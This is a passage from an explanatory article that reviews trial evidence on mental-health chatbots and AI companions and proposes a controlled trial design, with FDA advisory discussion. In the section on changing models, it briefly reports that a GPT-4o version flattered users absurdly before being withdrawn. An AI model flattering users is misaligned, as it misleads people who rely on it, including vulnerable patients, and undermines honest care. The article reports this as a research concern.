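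The averages for chatbots in the broadest review are close to those for mental health apps in general. *Current evidence on the efficacy of mental health smartphone apps* (Linardon, Torous and colleagues, 2024) combined 176 trials. An editorial in *JMIR Mental Health*, *Digital Mental Health Research Priorities, Revisited* (Birk, Kochhar and colleagues, 2026), gives its results as 0.26 to 0.28 for depression and anxiety. The similarity is only weak evidence that conversation doesn't make an app much more effective, because the two sets of trials may differ in their participants and control groups.

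Chatbots seem to relieve distress more than they increase happiness. Feng and colleagues found an effect of only 0.12 on life satisfaction and wellbeing, and almost none on positive feelings (0.03).

An average can also hide large differences between trials. A confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is, while a prediction interval shows where the true effect in a new, similar trial could plausibly fall. Gong and colleagues give prediction intervals of −0.13 to 1.23 for depression and −0.15 to 0.67 for anxiety, so a new CBT chatbot could help a great deal or not at all. For Sohn and colleagues' depression result, the published figures imply a rough prediction interval of −0.5 to 1.2.

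The interval for generative chatbots is even wider, from −0.85 to 1.67, with an average of 0.30 for all kinds of distress combined. Its midpoint is about 0.41, not 0.30, so the published ends may be slightly too high. The trials tested very different chatbots, including Therabot, some that helped students practise spoken English, and some that told patients about their anaesthesia before surgery.

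Gong and colleagues also repeated their depression analysis without five trials whose results were far from the rest, including the Polish trial, in which Fido did no better than a book. The average rose to 0.65 and the prediction interval no longer included zero, which they interpret as a sign of robustness. But removing outlying results always makes the remainder look more consistent, so the original interval is the better guide to what a new trial might find.

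In Sohn and colleagues' review, the effect on depression was 0.64 in clinical samples, 0.34 in people with milder problems and 0.07 in people without a relevant condition. "Clinical" was a broad category that included people with type 2 diabetes, irritable bowel syndrome and Parkinson's disease.

The reviewers' more convincing explanation for the larger effects is that people with few symptoms have little room to improve. They also suggest that regression to the mean may partly explain the larger effects, but it shouldn't, because comparing the randomised groups at the end of each trial cancels it out.

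### Why the reviews disagree about control groups

Feng and colleagues found no significant benefit over active controls, but a significantly larger effect against information or passive controls (p = 0.02). Gong and colleagues found a larger effect on depression against active controls (0.60) than against passive ones (0.49). Their effect on anxiety was smaller against active controls (0.18) than against passive ones (0.28), as expected, but neither difference was significant.

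There are too few trials to tell whether the effect depends on the type of control group. Gong and colleagues' confidence intervals are consistent with an effect on depression anywhere from about 0.2 smaller to 0.4 larger against active controls than against passive ones. Among generative chatbots, the effect was 0.20 larger against passive controls, plus or minus roughly 0.65. These comparisons could easily miss a real difference as large as the average effect.

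The reviews also define "active" differently. Gong and colleagues count "treatment as usual" as active, as do Feng and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues include routine care and continued support at school. But usual care amounts to almost nothing for some participants, and Goldberg and colleagues count minimal usual care as passive in a simplified version of their scheme. Feng and colleagues put an e-book in a separate information category, while Zhang and colleagues count reading material as active.

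Mixing strong and weak controls in one category can hide a real difference. Suppose chatbots have an effect of 0.5 against nothing or minimal usual care, but 0.1 against a well-matched activity. If half of the trials labelled "active" really used minimal usual care, the average effect in that category would be 0.3. The gap between active and passive controls would shrink from 0.4 to 0.2, and reviewers would need about four times as many trials to detect it.

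Two of the reviews, by Feng and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, also excluded control groups that used another chatbot, so a comparison like ChatMind's with ChatGPT would not count. Such comparisons could best isolate the effect of a chatbot's content. The reviews' "active" controls can show how chatbots compare with reading or usual care, but not whether a therapy chatbot works better than ordinary conversation with an AI.

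Even if every control were labelled correctly, these analyses would still compare different trials, and researchers do not choose controls at random. If they tend to use active controls when they recruit more severely depressed people, who have more room to improve, the larger benefit for those people could cancel out the effect of the stronger control. This might explain Gong and colleagues' odd result for depression, though chance could explain it just as well.

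Zhang and colleagues' comparison of two kinds of chatbot has the same problem, because the two kinds were tested in different trials, with different participants and outcomes. They estimate an effect of 0.77 for chatbots that mainly offered company or emotional support, and practically zero for those that helped with tasks. The month-long British trial compared warm and cold versions of the same model directly and found no difference in emotional health.

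The type of control probably matters, as the depression results for ChatMind and Kai suggest. Michopoulos and colleagues also found clear differences between control conditions in their much larger set of psychotherapy trials. The chatbot reviews are too small, and their categories too mixed, to estimate how much of the average benefit would remain if the control group did a well-matched activity.

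### Videos, articles and infographics as the control

People who don't use a mental health app often look for help online. In *Popular Online Content as a Treatment-as-Usual Control*, Kaveladze, Schueller and Mohr (2026) examined whether such content could serve as a realistic control. They reanalysed two trials of short self-guided programmes, neither of which involved a chatbot.

The first trial randomly assigned 916 people with raised depression or anxiety scores to one of three activities lasting 10 to 20 minutes. One group completed a programme that encouraged them to become more active, a second searched the web for helpful material, and a third browsed a library of 120 videos, articles and other items, half of them suggested by students and members of online support communities. The second trial assigned 431 lonely adults to a programme for loneliness, a similar library, or a control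 activity that encouraged them to share their feelings with people close to them.

Eight weeks later, distress had fallen by an effect size of 0.40 across the first trial, and loneliness by 0.53 across the second. The groups within each trial hardly differed, with between-group effect sizes below 0.15 in the first and below 0.12 in the second. Participants in the first trial found the library about as credible as the purpose-built programme. Both trials were too small to rule out slight differences, and a planning error left the second especially short of participants.

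Birk and colleagues cite this result, along with the ChatMind trial, as evidence of the "nonspecific effects of digital engagement". ChatMind's untreated group gives that reading some support, but the library trials had no untreated group, so their shared improvement could have happened without any digital engagement. It is also unlikely that 20 minutes of videos made people half a standard deviation less lonely two months later. Regression to the mean is a likelier explanation, since both trials admitted only people with high scores. If first and last scores had a correlation of 0.7, people who started 1.3 standard deviations above average would be expected to drop by about 0.4 standard deviations without help.

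A library is still a useful control for someone deciding whether an app is worth building, because it is closer to what people would do without the app than a waiting list with no support. But Kaveladze and colleagues note that people increasingly turn to conversational AI for emotional support, so usual online help may come to include a chatbot.

In the first trial, 26% of the people told to search the web dropped out during the activity, compared with 10% of those given the library and 5% of those given the programme. Unguided searching is the more realistic control, but such uneven dropout could bias the comparison.

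### Missing trials and missing months

Publication bias may inflate the average benefit. Reviewers look for it with Egger's test, which checks whether small trials report larger effects than large ones. Sohn and colleagues found this pattern for depression (p = 0.002) but not for anxiety. Feng and colleagues also found it for depression, although a standard correction left their estimate almost unchanged. Gong and colleagues found no sign of it.

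Unpublished failures are one possible cause, and the choice of participants is another. The three largest trials in Sohn and colleagues' depression analysis recruited students, health workers and women at risk of an eating disorder, none of whom were selected for depression. Small effects in these trials could be due to participants having little depression to relieve.

For generative chatbots, Zhang and colleagues estimate that clearly significant results were about 3.5 times as likely to enter their analysis as other results. Correcting for this selection should normally lower the average effect, but it raised theirs from 0.41 to 0.54. With only 14 trials, the correction is too unstable to rely on.

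Most of the published trials also have weaknesses. Sohn and colleagues judged 35 of 39 trials to be at high risk of bias, most often because participants who knew their group rated their own symptoms. Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 14 trials they reviewed to be at low risk. Gong and colleagues rated the certainty of their end-of-treatment results as low, so the true effects may differ substantially from the estimates. Bias may not explain the whole benefit, however, because the four depression trials at low risk of bias in the same review had the largest average effect, 0.78.

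Dropout is another common weakness. In the app trials that Kraiss and colleagues reviewed, 28.0% of people left the app groups and 23.7% left the comparison groups. If the additional people who left the app groups would have scored a full standard deviation worse than those who stayed, including them would have worsened the app groups' average by about 0.06 standard deviations, a fifth of an effect of 0.3. The bias could be larger if the other people who dropped out also differed between the groups.

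Only 11 of the 29 trials in Gong and colleagues' review checked whether the benefit lasted by measuring people again after treatment ended, and only one continued to six months. The effect on depression at follow-up was 0.32 (0.09 to 0.55), based on nine trials, with low certainty. For anxiety it was 0.19 (−0.04 to 0.43), based on eight trials, with very low certainty. The prediction intervals, −0.29 to 0.93 for depression and −0.46 to 0.84 for anxiety, include both harm and a large benefit.

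*The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* (Tieu, Agyapong-Opoku and Agyapong, 2026) surveyed 14 earlier reviews and concluded that the evidence remains inconclusive, partly because long-term studies are lacking. One of those reviews, of 32 studies, found short-term benefits on many outcomes but no significant long-term benefits.

This gap is partly due to waiting lists. Once the people on the list get the chatbot, as they did after week eight in the Therabot trial, researchers no longer have an untreated group to compare with the first users.

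Only a third of the trials contributed to the later figure for depression, so the fall from 0.55 to 0.32 doesn't prove that the benefit fades. Even if the difference between the groups does shrink, users may not have relapsed. Suppose that a chatbot's users recover by week four and stay well, while the control group recovers naturally by week twelve. A trial would show a clear benefit at four weeks and none at twelve, although the chatbot's users had recovered up to two months sooner.

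## Designing a trial that separates the causes of improvement

The ChatMind and Kai trials each compared a chatbot with two control groups. A trial of a companion app could separate more of the causes of improvement with three. Suppose that researchers recruit lonely adults who don't yet use a companion and randomly assign them to one of four groups for four weeks:

- surveys only, with no activity and no promise of an app afterwards;
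- a diary, in which people write about their day for ten minutes;
- a neutral chatbot, which chats for ten minutes a day about subjects like food and films, offers no emotional support and remembers nothing;
- the companion, which chats for ten minutes a day, responds warmly, asks about people's lives and remembers the answers.

Everyone gets the same pay and answers the same questionnaires on the same days. The questionnaires arrive at a fixed hour, because a score taken straight after a chat would mostly capture brief relief. Both chatbots have the same name and appearance, so their users don't know which one the researchers expect to do better.

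The table gives invented average scores on a loneliness scale from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

| Group | At the start | After four weeks | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys only | 54 | 51 | 3 |
| Diary | 54 | 50 | 4 |
| Neutral chatbot | 54 | 49 | 5 |
| Companion | 54 | 47 | 7 |

A company that tested only the companion would report an improvement of 7 points. Subtracting one group's improvement from another's gives a more detailed account:

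| Comparison | Points | What it estimates | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys only, before and after | 3 | Change without any activity | Natural recovery, regression to the mean, adaptation, answering questionnaires |
| Diary minus surveys only | 1 | Keeping a diary | Routine, reminders, putting feelings into words, expectancy |
| Neutral chatbot minus diary | 1 | Chatting to an AI instead of writing | Conversation, novelty, less reflection, any difference in expectancy |
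| Companion minus neutral chatbot | 2 | The companion's particular design | Warmth, memory, personal subjects, any difference in expectancy |
| Companion minus surveys only | 4 | Being given the companion | Everything except change over time |

The last comparison matters most to a lonely person who would otherwise do nothing. A developer deciding whether warmth and memory are worth building would learn more from the 2-point difference between the chatbots.

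The steps add up to 4 points by arithmetic, but each one doesn't necessarily measure the effect of a separate ingredient of the companion. Diary writers may reflect on their troubles more than people who chat about films. If reflection helps, the diary and neutral chatbot groups could improve equally even though conversation also helps. To separate the effect of warmth from those of memory and subject matter, researchers would need more versions of the chatbot, as in the month-long British trial.

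A fifth group could answer only the final survey. If its members reported more loneliness than the surveys-only group, answering the earlier surveys probably lowered the surveys-only group's scores, as in the experiments by Anvari and colleagues.

### Measuring people again before they start

If researchers admit people for being lonely, they should not use the admission score as the "before" score. Suppose the population averages 40 on the scale, the people admitted average 60, and scores a week apart correlate at 0.7. By the regression formula, the same people will average 54 a week later. A trial that measured improvement from 60 would add those 6 points to every group's improvement.

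The researchers could instead measure everyone twice more before assigning the groups, and use the average of those two scores as the baseline. They should keep people whose scores have dropped by then, because requiring another high score would again select people who happened to be having a bad day.

This reduces regression to the mean but may not remove it. If the correlation between the admission score and the final score is only 0.6, the expected final average is 52 even with no real change in the population. Regression would then account for 2 of the surveys-only group's 3 points. The comparisons between groups are valid either way.

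In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of InsightApp for Anxiety, Valued Action, and Psychological Resilience*, Amo and Lieder (2025) tested an anxiety app after a four-day run-in during which both groups only filled in an evening survey. One group then used the app's coping exercises for a week while the other used a placebo version that trained general thinking skills. The researchers replaced 37 of the 228 people they first enrolled, including some who never started, so early losses did not shrink the sample.

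Daily surveys can also detect effects that occasional questionnaires miss. Amo and Lieder found no significant difference between the groups on general measures of mental health and wellbeing, but on stressful days anxiety rose about 15% less among people with the real exercises. A trial of an AI companion could test whether lonely evenings become easier, even if average loneliness stays the same.

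### Changing what people expect

Researchers should measure expectancy after participants learn their group but before they use anything. Measuring it before assignment would not show how learning their group changed participants' expectations, since the groups should have the same hopes on average at that point. If researchers wait until after a week of use, people who already feel better may say they had expected to. One simple question would be enough, such as how lonely participants think they will be in four weeks.

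If companion users expect more improvement than neutral-chatbot users, expectancy might explain part of the 2-point difference. The correlation of 0.18 between expectations and outcomes in psychotherapy gives a rough estimate of how much. If the whole correlation is causal and the two groups' expectations differ by half a standard deviation, then with a standard deviation of 10 points for loneliness, expectancy would account for 0.18 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.9 points.

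A better test is to vary expectancy at random. In a balanced placebo design, researchers vary what people receive and what they are led to expect independently of each other. Here, half of each chatbot group would read a plain description of its chatbot, and the other half a hopeful one:

| Loneliness after four weeks | Plain description | Hopeful description | Effect of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
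| Neutral chatbot | 49.5 | 48.5 | 1 |
| Companion | 48 | 46 | 2 |
| Companion's advantage | 1.5 | 2.5 | |

In this invented result, the hopeful description lowers loneliness by 1.5 points on average, and the companion still has a 1.5-point advantage without it. That advantage still includes some effect of expectancy, since people have their own hopes for a chatbot however it is described. The hopeful description also seems to help companion users 1 point more than the comparison group, but confirming that difference would take about 16 times as many people as detecting the companion's average advantage of 2 points.

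The design often depends on deception. In drug studies, researchers may tell people who receive the drug that they have a placebo, and tell people who receive the placebo that they have the drug. Telling lonely people that an untested chatbot will cure their loneliness would be wrong, and some might put off getting other help. Participants may also not believe the lie. When De Freitas and colleagues told people that a chatbot was human, most did not believe it.

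A milder option is to keep both descriptions true but vary what they include. The hopeful description could include the finding that people often feel better after a short chat with an AI, while the plain one covers only how to use the app. Participants could also agree in advance to have some information withheld until the end. Researchers would have to wait until after the last questionnaire to explain the design, and should never mislead anyone about what the chatbot can do in a crisis.

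### Stopping, and withdrawing a companion people already have

After four weeks, the researchers would switch off both chatbots, ask the diary group to stop writing, and keep surveying everyone. They should measure loneliness more than once in the following months, because a companion user might miss the chatbot for a few days, and with only one early survey the researchers could mistake that for a lasting loss of benefit. Some participants will move to another app, so the researchers should also ask about other apps.

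This trial would still provide little evidence about people who have confided in a companion for years. To study them, researchers could use randomised withdrawal, in which all participants already use the product and a random half stop. The experiment in which people gave up ChatGPT used this approach, but few of its participants used AI for company.

Stopping use of a companion can affect people both through the loss of any continuing benefit and through the distress of separation. The timing of these effects may help to tell them apart. If after three days people who paused are much lonelier than those who kept using the companion, but after six weeks they are no lonelier, most of the early difference was probably due to separation. If the difference lasts, the companion may have been relieving loneliness all along, although some people may grieve for longer than six weeks.

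A trial that asks users to pause their companion must meet strict ethical limits. Researchers should not pay people so much that they feel unable to refuse, and should let anyone resume at once without losing money. They must keep the companion's memories intact, because deleting them would make the loss permanent. People who are at risk of suicide or have nobody else to talk to should not take part, so a finding that pausing is harmless would not apply to them.

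A gentler version would randomly offer some users help with cutting down and let them decide whether to take it. It would need many more participants, because many of those offered help would decline it or change little.

### How many people the trial needs

When two groups of n people have the same standard deviation, the uncertainty (standard error) of the difference between their averages is √(2/n) standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the true difference must be about 2.8 times that. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, which sets the threshold for significance, and 0.84, which provides the 80%. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives

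n = 15.7/d² people in each group.

Adjusting for a baseline score that has a correlation r with the final score multiplies the required sample size by 1 − r². When r is 0.7, the trial needs about half as many people (a factor of 0.51). The table assumes a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Difference in points | Effect size (d) | People per group | With baseline adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (companion minus surveys only) | 0.4 | 98 | 50 |
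| 3 | 0.3 | 175 | 89 |
| 2 (companion minus neutral chatbot) | 0.2 | 393 | 200 |
| 1 (each smaller step) | 0.1 | 1,570 | 800 |

If a fifth of participants drop out, a trial that needs 200 people in each of its four groups has to recruit 250 per group, or 1,000 in all. Estimating the 1-point steps would take about 4,000 people. Strictly correcting for three planned comparisons raises the multiplier in the sample-size formula from 15.7 to about 21, which increases the required sample by another third. Few companies would pay for a trial that large, so most researchers should choose one main comparison and describe the rest as exploratory.

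The two baseline measurements reduce the number of participants needed. If each correlates at 0.7 with the other and with the final score, their average correlates at about 0.76 with the final score, and the number needed falls from 200 to about 167. But admitting only lonely people narrows the range of scores and lowers the correlations. Adjusting for a single baseline that correlates at 0.5 with the final score would reduce the number of participants needed by only a quarter.

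Researchers also need to state in advance the smallest effect they would care about. Suppose they choose 2 points, because users say that a smaller change would not be worth ten minutes a day. With 200 people per group and baseline adjustment, the confidence interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the estimate. If the companion comes out 0.3 points better than the neutral chatbot, the interval runs from −1.1 to 1.7, so the researchers can rule out a 2-point benefit. If it comes out 0.9 points better, the result is also not significant, but the interval reaches 2.3, so they cannot rule out a 2-point benefit.

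With 50 people per group, the interval would extend 2.8 points either way, so even an estimate of zero would still be consistent with a 2-point benefit. If the researchers choose the threshold after seeing the results, a developer can dismiss a 1.5-point harm as trivial and advertise a 1.5-point benefit as meaningful.

### Control groups with chatbots of their own

People in the control groups can open ChatGPT whenever they like. Druart and colleagues cite a British study in which 37% of adults had used such tools for emotional or mental health support. Nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026) from GAO, the US Congress's audit office.

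Suppose 30% of the surveys-only group start using a companion and get its full 4-point benefit. The group's average then improves by another 1.2 points, and the companion's measured advantage shrinks from 4 points to 2.8. Detecting the smaller difference takes about twice as many people.

The researchers should still analyse everyone in their assigned group and ask about outside use in every survey. They can then divide the 2.8-point difference by the 70-percentage-point gap in use between the groups, which gives the original 4 points. This calculation works only if outside companions help as much as the tested one and being assigned to a group has no other effect on loneliness.

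### Models that change, people who leave and people in danger

A companion can change during the trial. At a meeting of the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee in November 2025, the physician Omer Liran recalled that OpenAI had released a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users absurdly, then withdrawn it. A therapy app that always used the latest version would have flattered its patients too. Ray Dorsey, a neurologist on the committee, compared the problem to a drug trial, saying that people prescribed fluoxetine after a 12-week trial should still be getting fluoxetine.

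The safest course is to freeze the model and its instructions for the whole trial. But companies retire old models, and Birk and colleagues consider research on models no longer in use to be generally of historical interest. If an update is unavoidable, both chatbots should run on the same underlying model and get the update on the same day. The update can still change the companion's advantage, but it won't alter only one of the chatbots. Birk and colleagues also want researchers to report the model version, the hidden instructions and the safety filters, since "we tested ChatGPT" could describe many different products.

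Researchers can also test several models at once. *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Innolitics, describes a study by Limbic of four language models, each used alone and inside the company's therapy software. Session quality varied when the models were used alone but was similar when they ran inside the software. But clinicians rated single sessions, so the study can't show whether the choice of model affects recovery.

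To limit dropout, the researchers should pay people for answering surveys, whether or not they use the chatbot, and keep contacting those who stop. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025) reports that the psychologist Patricia Arean told the committee that people take part more fully when a trial includes some human contact. All four groups would need the same amount of contact so that it doesn't become another difference between them.

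The analysis should also show how bad the missing results would have to be to change the conclusion. If 20% of companion users leave, researchers might assume they did as well as those who stayed. The 2-point advantage over the neutral chatbot would disappear if those who left actually finished 10 points, or a full standard deviation, lonelier than assumed. A smaller gap would reduce the advantage without erasing it.

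Safety work can also create a difference between the groups. In the Therabot trial, only the app's users had messages for staff to review. In the four-group trial, staff reviewing messages would find more crises among companion users than in the surveys-only group. If they phone more companion users as a result, some of the apparent benefit may come from the calls. Staff can reduce this imbalance by asking every group the same questions about suicidal thoughts and following up the answers in the same way. They must act on a dangerous message even when the control group has no equivalent, and should report how many people they contacted in each group.

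Excluding everyone at risk would make the trial easier to run but less useful. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist on the committee, warned that developers often exclude the people who will later use the product. Liran wanted trials to look for harms that depression questionnaires miss, such as isolation and lost friendships. A companion trial should therefore measure time spent with other people as well as loneliness.

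### What the FDA's advisers said about control groups

In its briefing for the committee's meeting on 6 November 2025, the FDA noted that placebo response is high in behavioural health trials. It said it normally expects a sham or active control that matches the tested device in everything, including how long and how often people use it, except the therapeutic element. The meeting covered generative AI devices for treating or diagnosing psychiatric conditions, not companions sold only for friendship.

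McKay (2025) reports in *A New Mental Health Rx?* that FDA official Pamela Scott asked the committee what control groups would be reasonable for a generative AI therapy. The committee reached no firm answer, but its members clearly wanted more than a waiting list. For research in the same field, psychiatrist John Torous proposed a set of comparisons close to the four-group design, including no intervention, a mindfulness app and a chatbot that talks about the weather.

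Dorsey said that waiting-list control groups overstate a treatment's efficacy. He proposed giving the control group a basic app with advice such as exercising more, and the other group the same app with a chatbot added. Participants might then not know which version was being tested. This would work less well in a trial advertised as a test of AI therapy, because anyone without a chatbot could guess they were in the control group. Giving the control group a neutral chatbot would hide the difference better.

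In *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, objected that many trials of new medical devices have no comparison group, even though depression and stress come and go without treatment.

The two official accounts of the meeting differ slightly in how strongly they question wait-list controls. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) reports that the committee felt waiting lists "may not be ideal controls". The minutes, which the chair approved later, report that the committee supported "robust comparators beyond wait-list controls". Neither document names a preferred alternative. The committee only advises the FDA, so its views are not agency requirements.

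The FDA has issued no rule on the question since. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The paper asks 26 questions, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). The comment period closed on 19 October, and *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the agency received hundreds of comments.

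One proposal in the paper is to assess AI devices somewhat as hospitals assess doctors, by setting benchmarks and then confirming performance in clinical settings. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Thomas Maddox, a member of the committee, suggested something similar in 2025 because he worried that a long list of required outcomes would stop any device from reaching patients.

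Neither approach can replace a control group. In Limbic's study, clinicians rated the company's software above human therapists without knowing which had led each session. Yet Limbic's earlier app lowered depression no more than a workbook did. A chatbot can conduct a session skilfully even if patients improve no more than they would have without it.

Monitoring after sale can reveal crises, overuse and faults in an updated model, but a before-and-after comparison of users can't by itself separate the product's effect from natural recovery. Limbic's newer telephone therapy agent, Unpacked, is available to some American patients under an FDA pilot programme that lets companies collect part of the evidence after launch. If more people want such a service than its clinicians can supervise, the company could offer the first places by lottery and survey everyone who applied. This would have the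 faults of any waiting-list comparison, but it would show how much applicants improved without the product.
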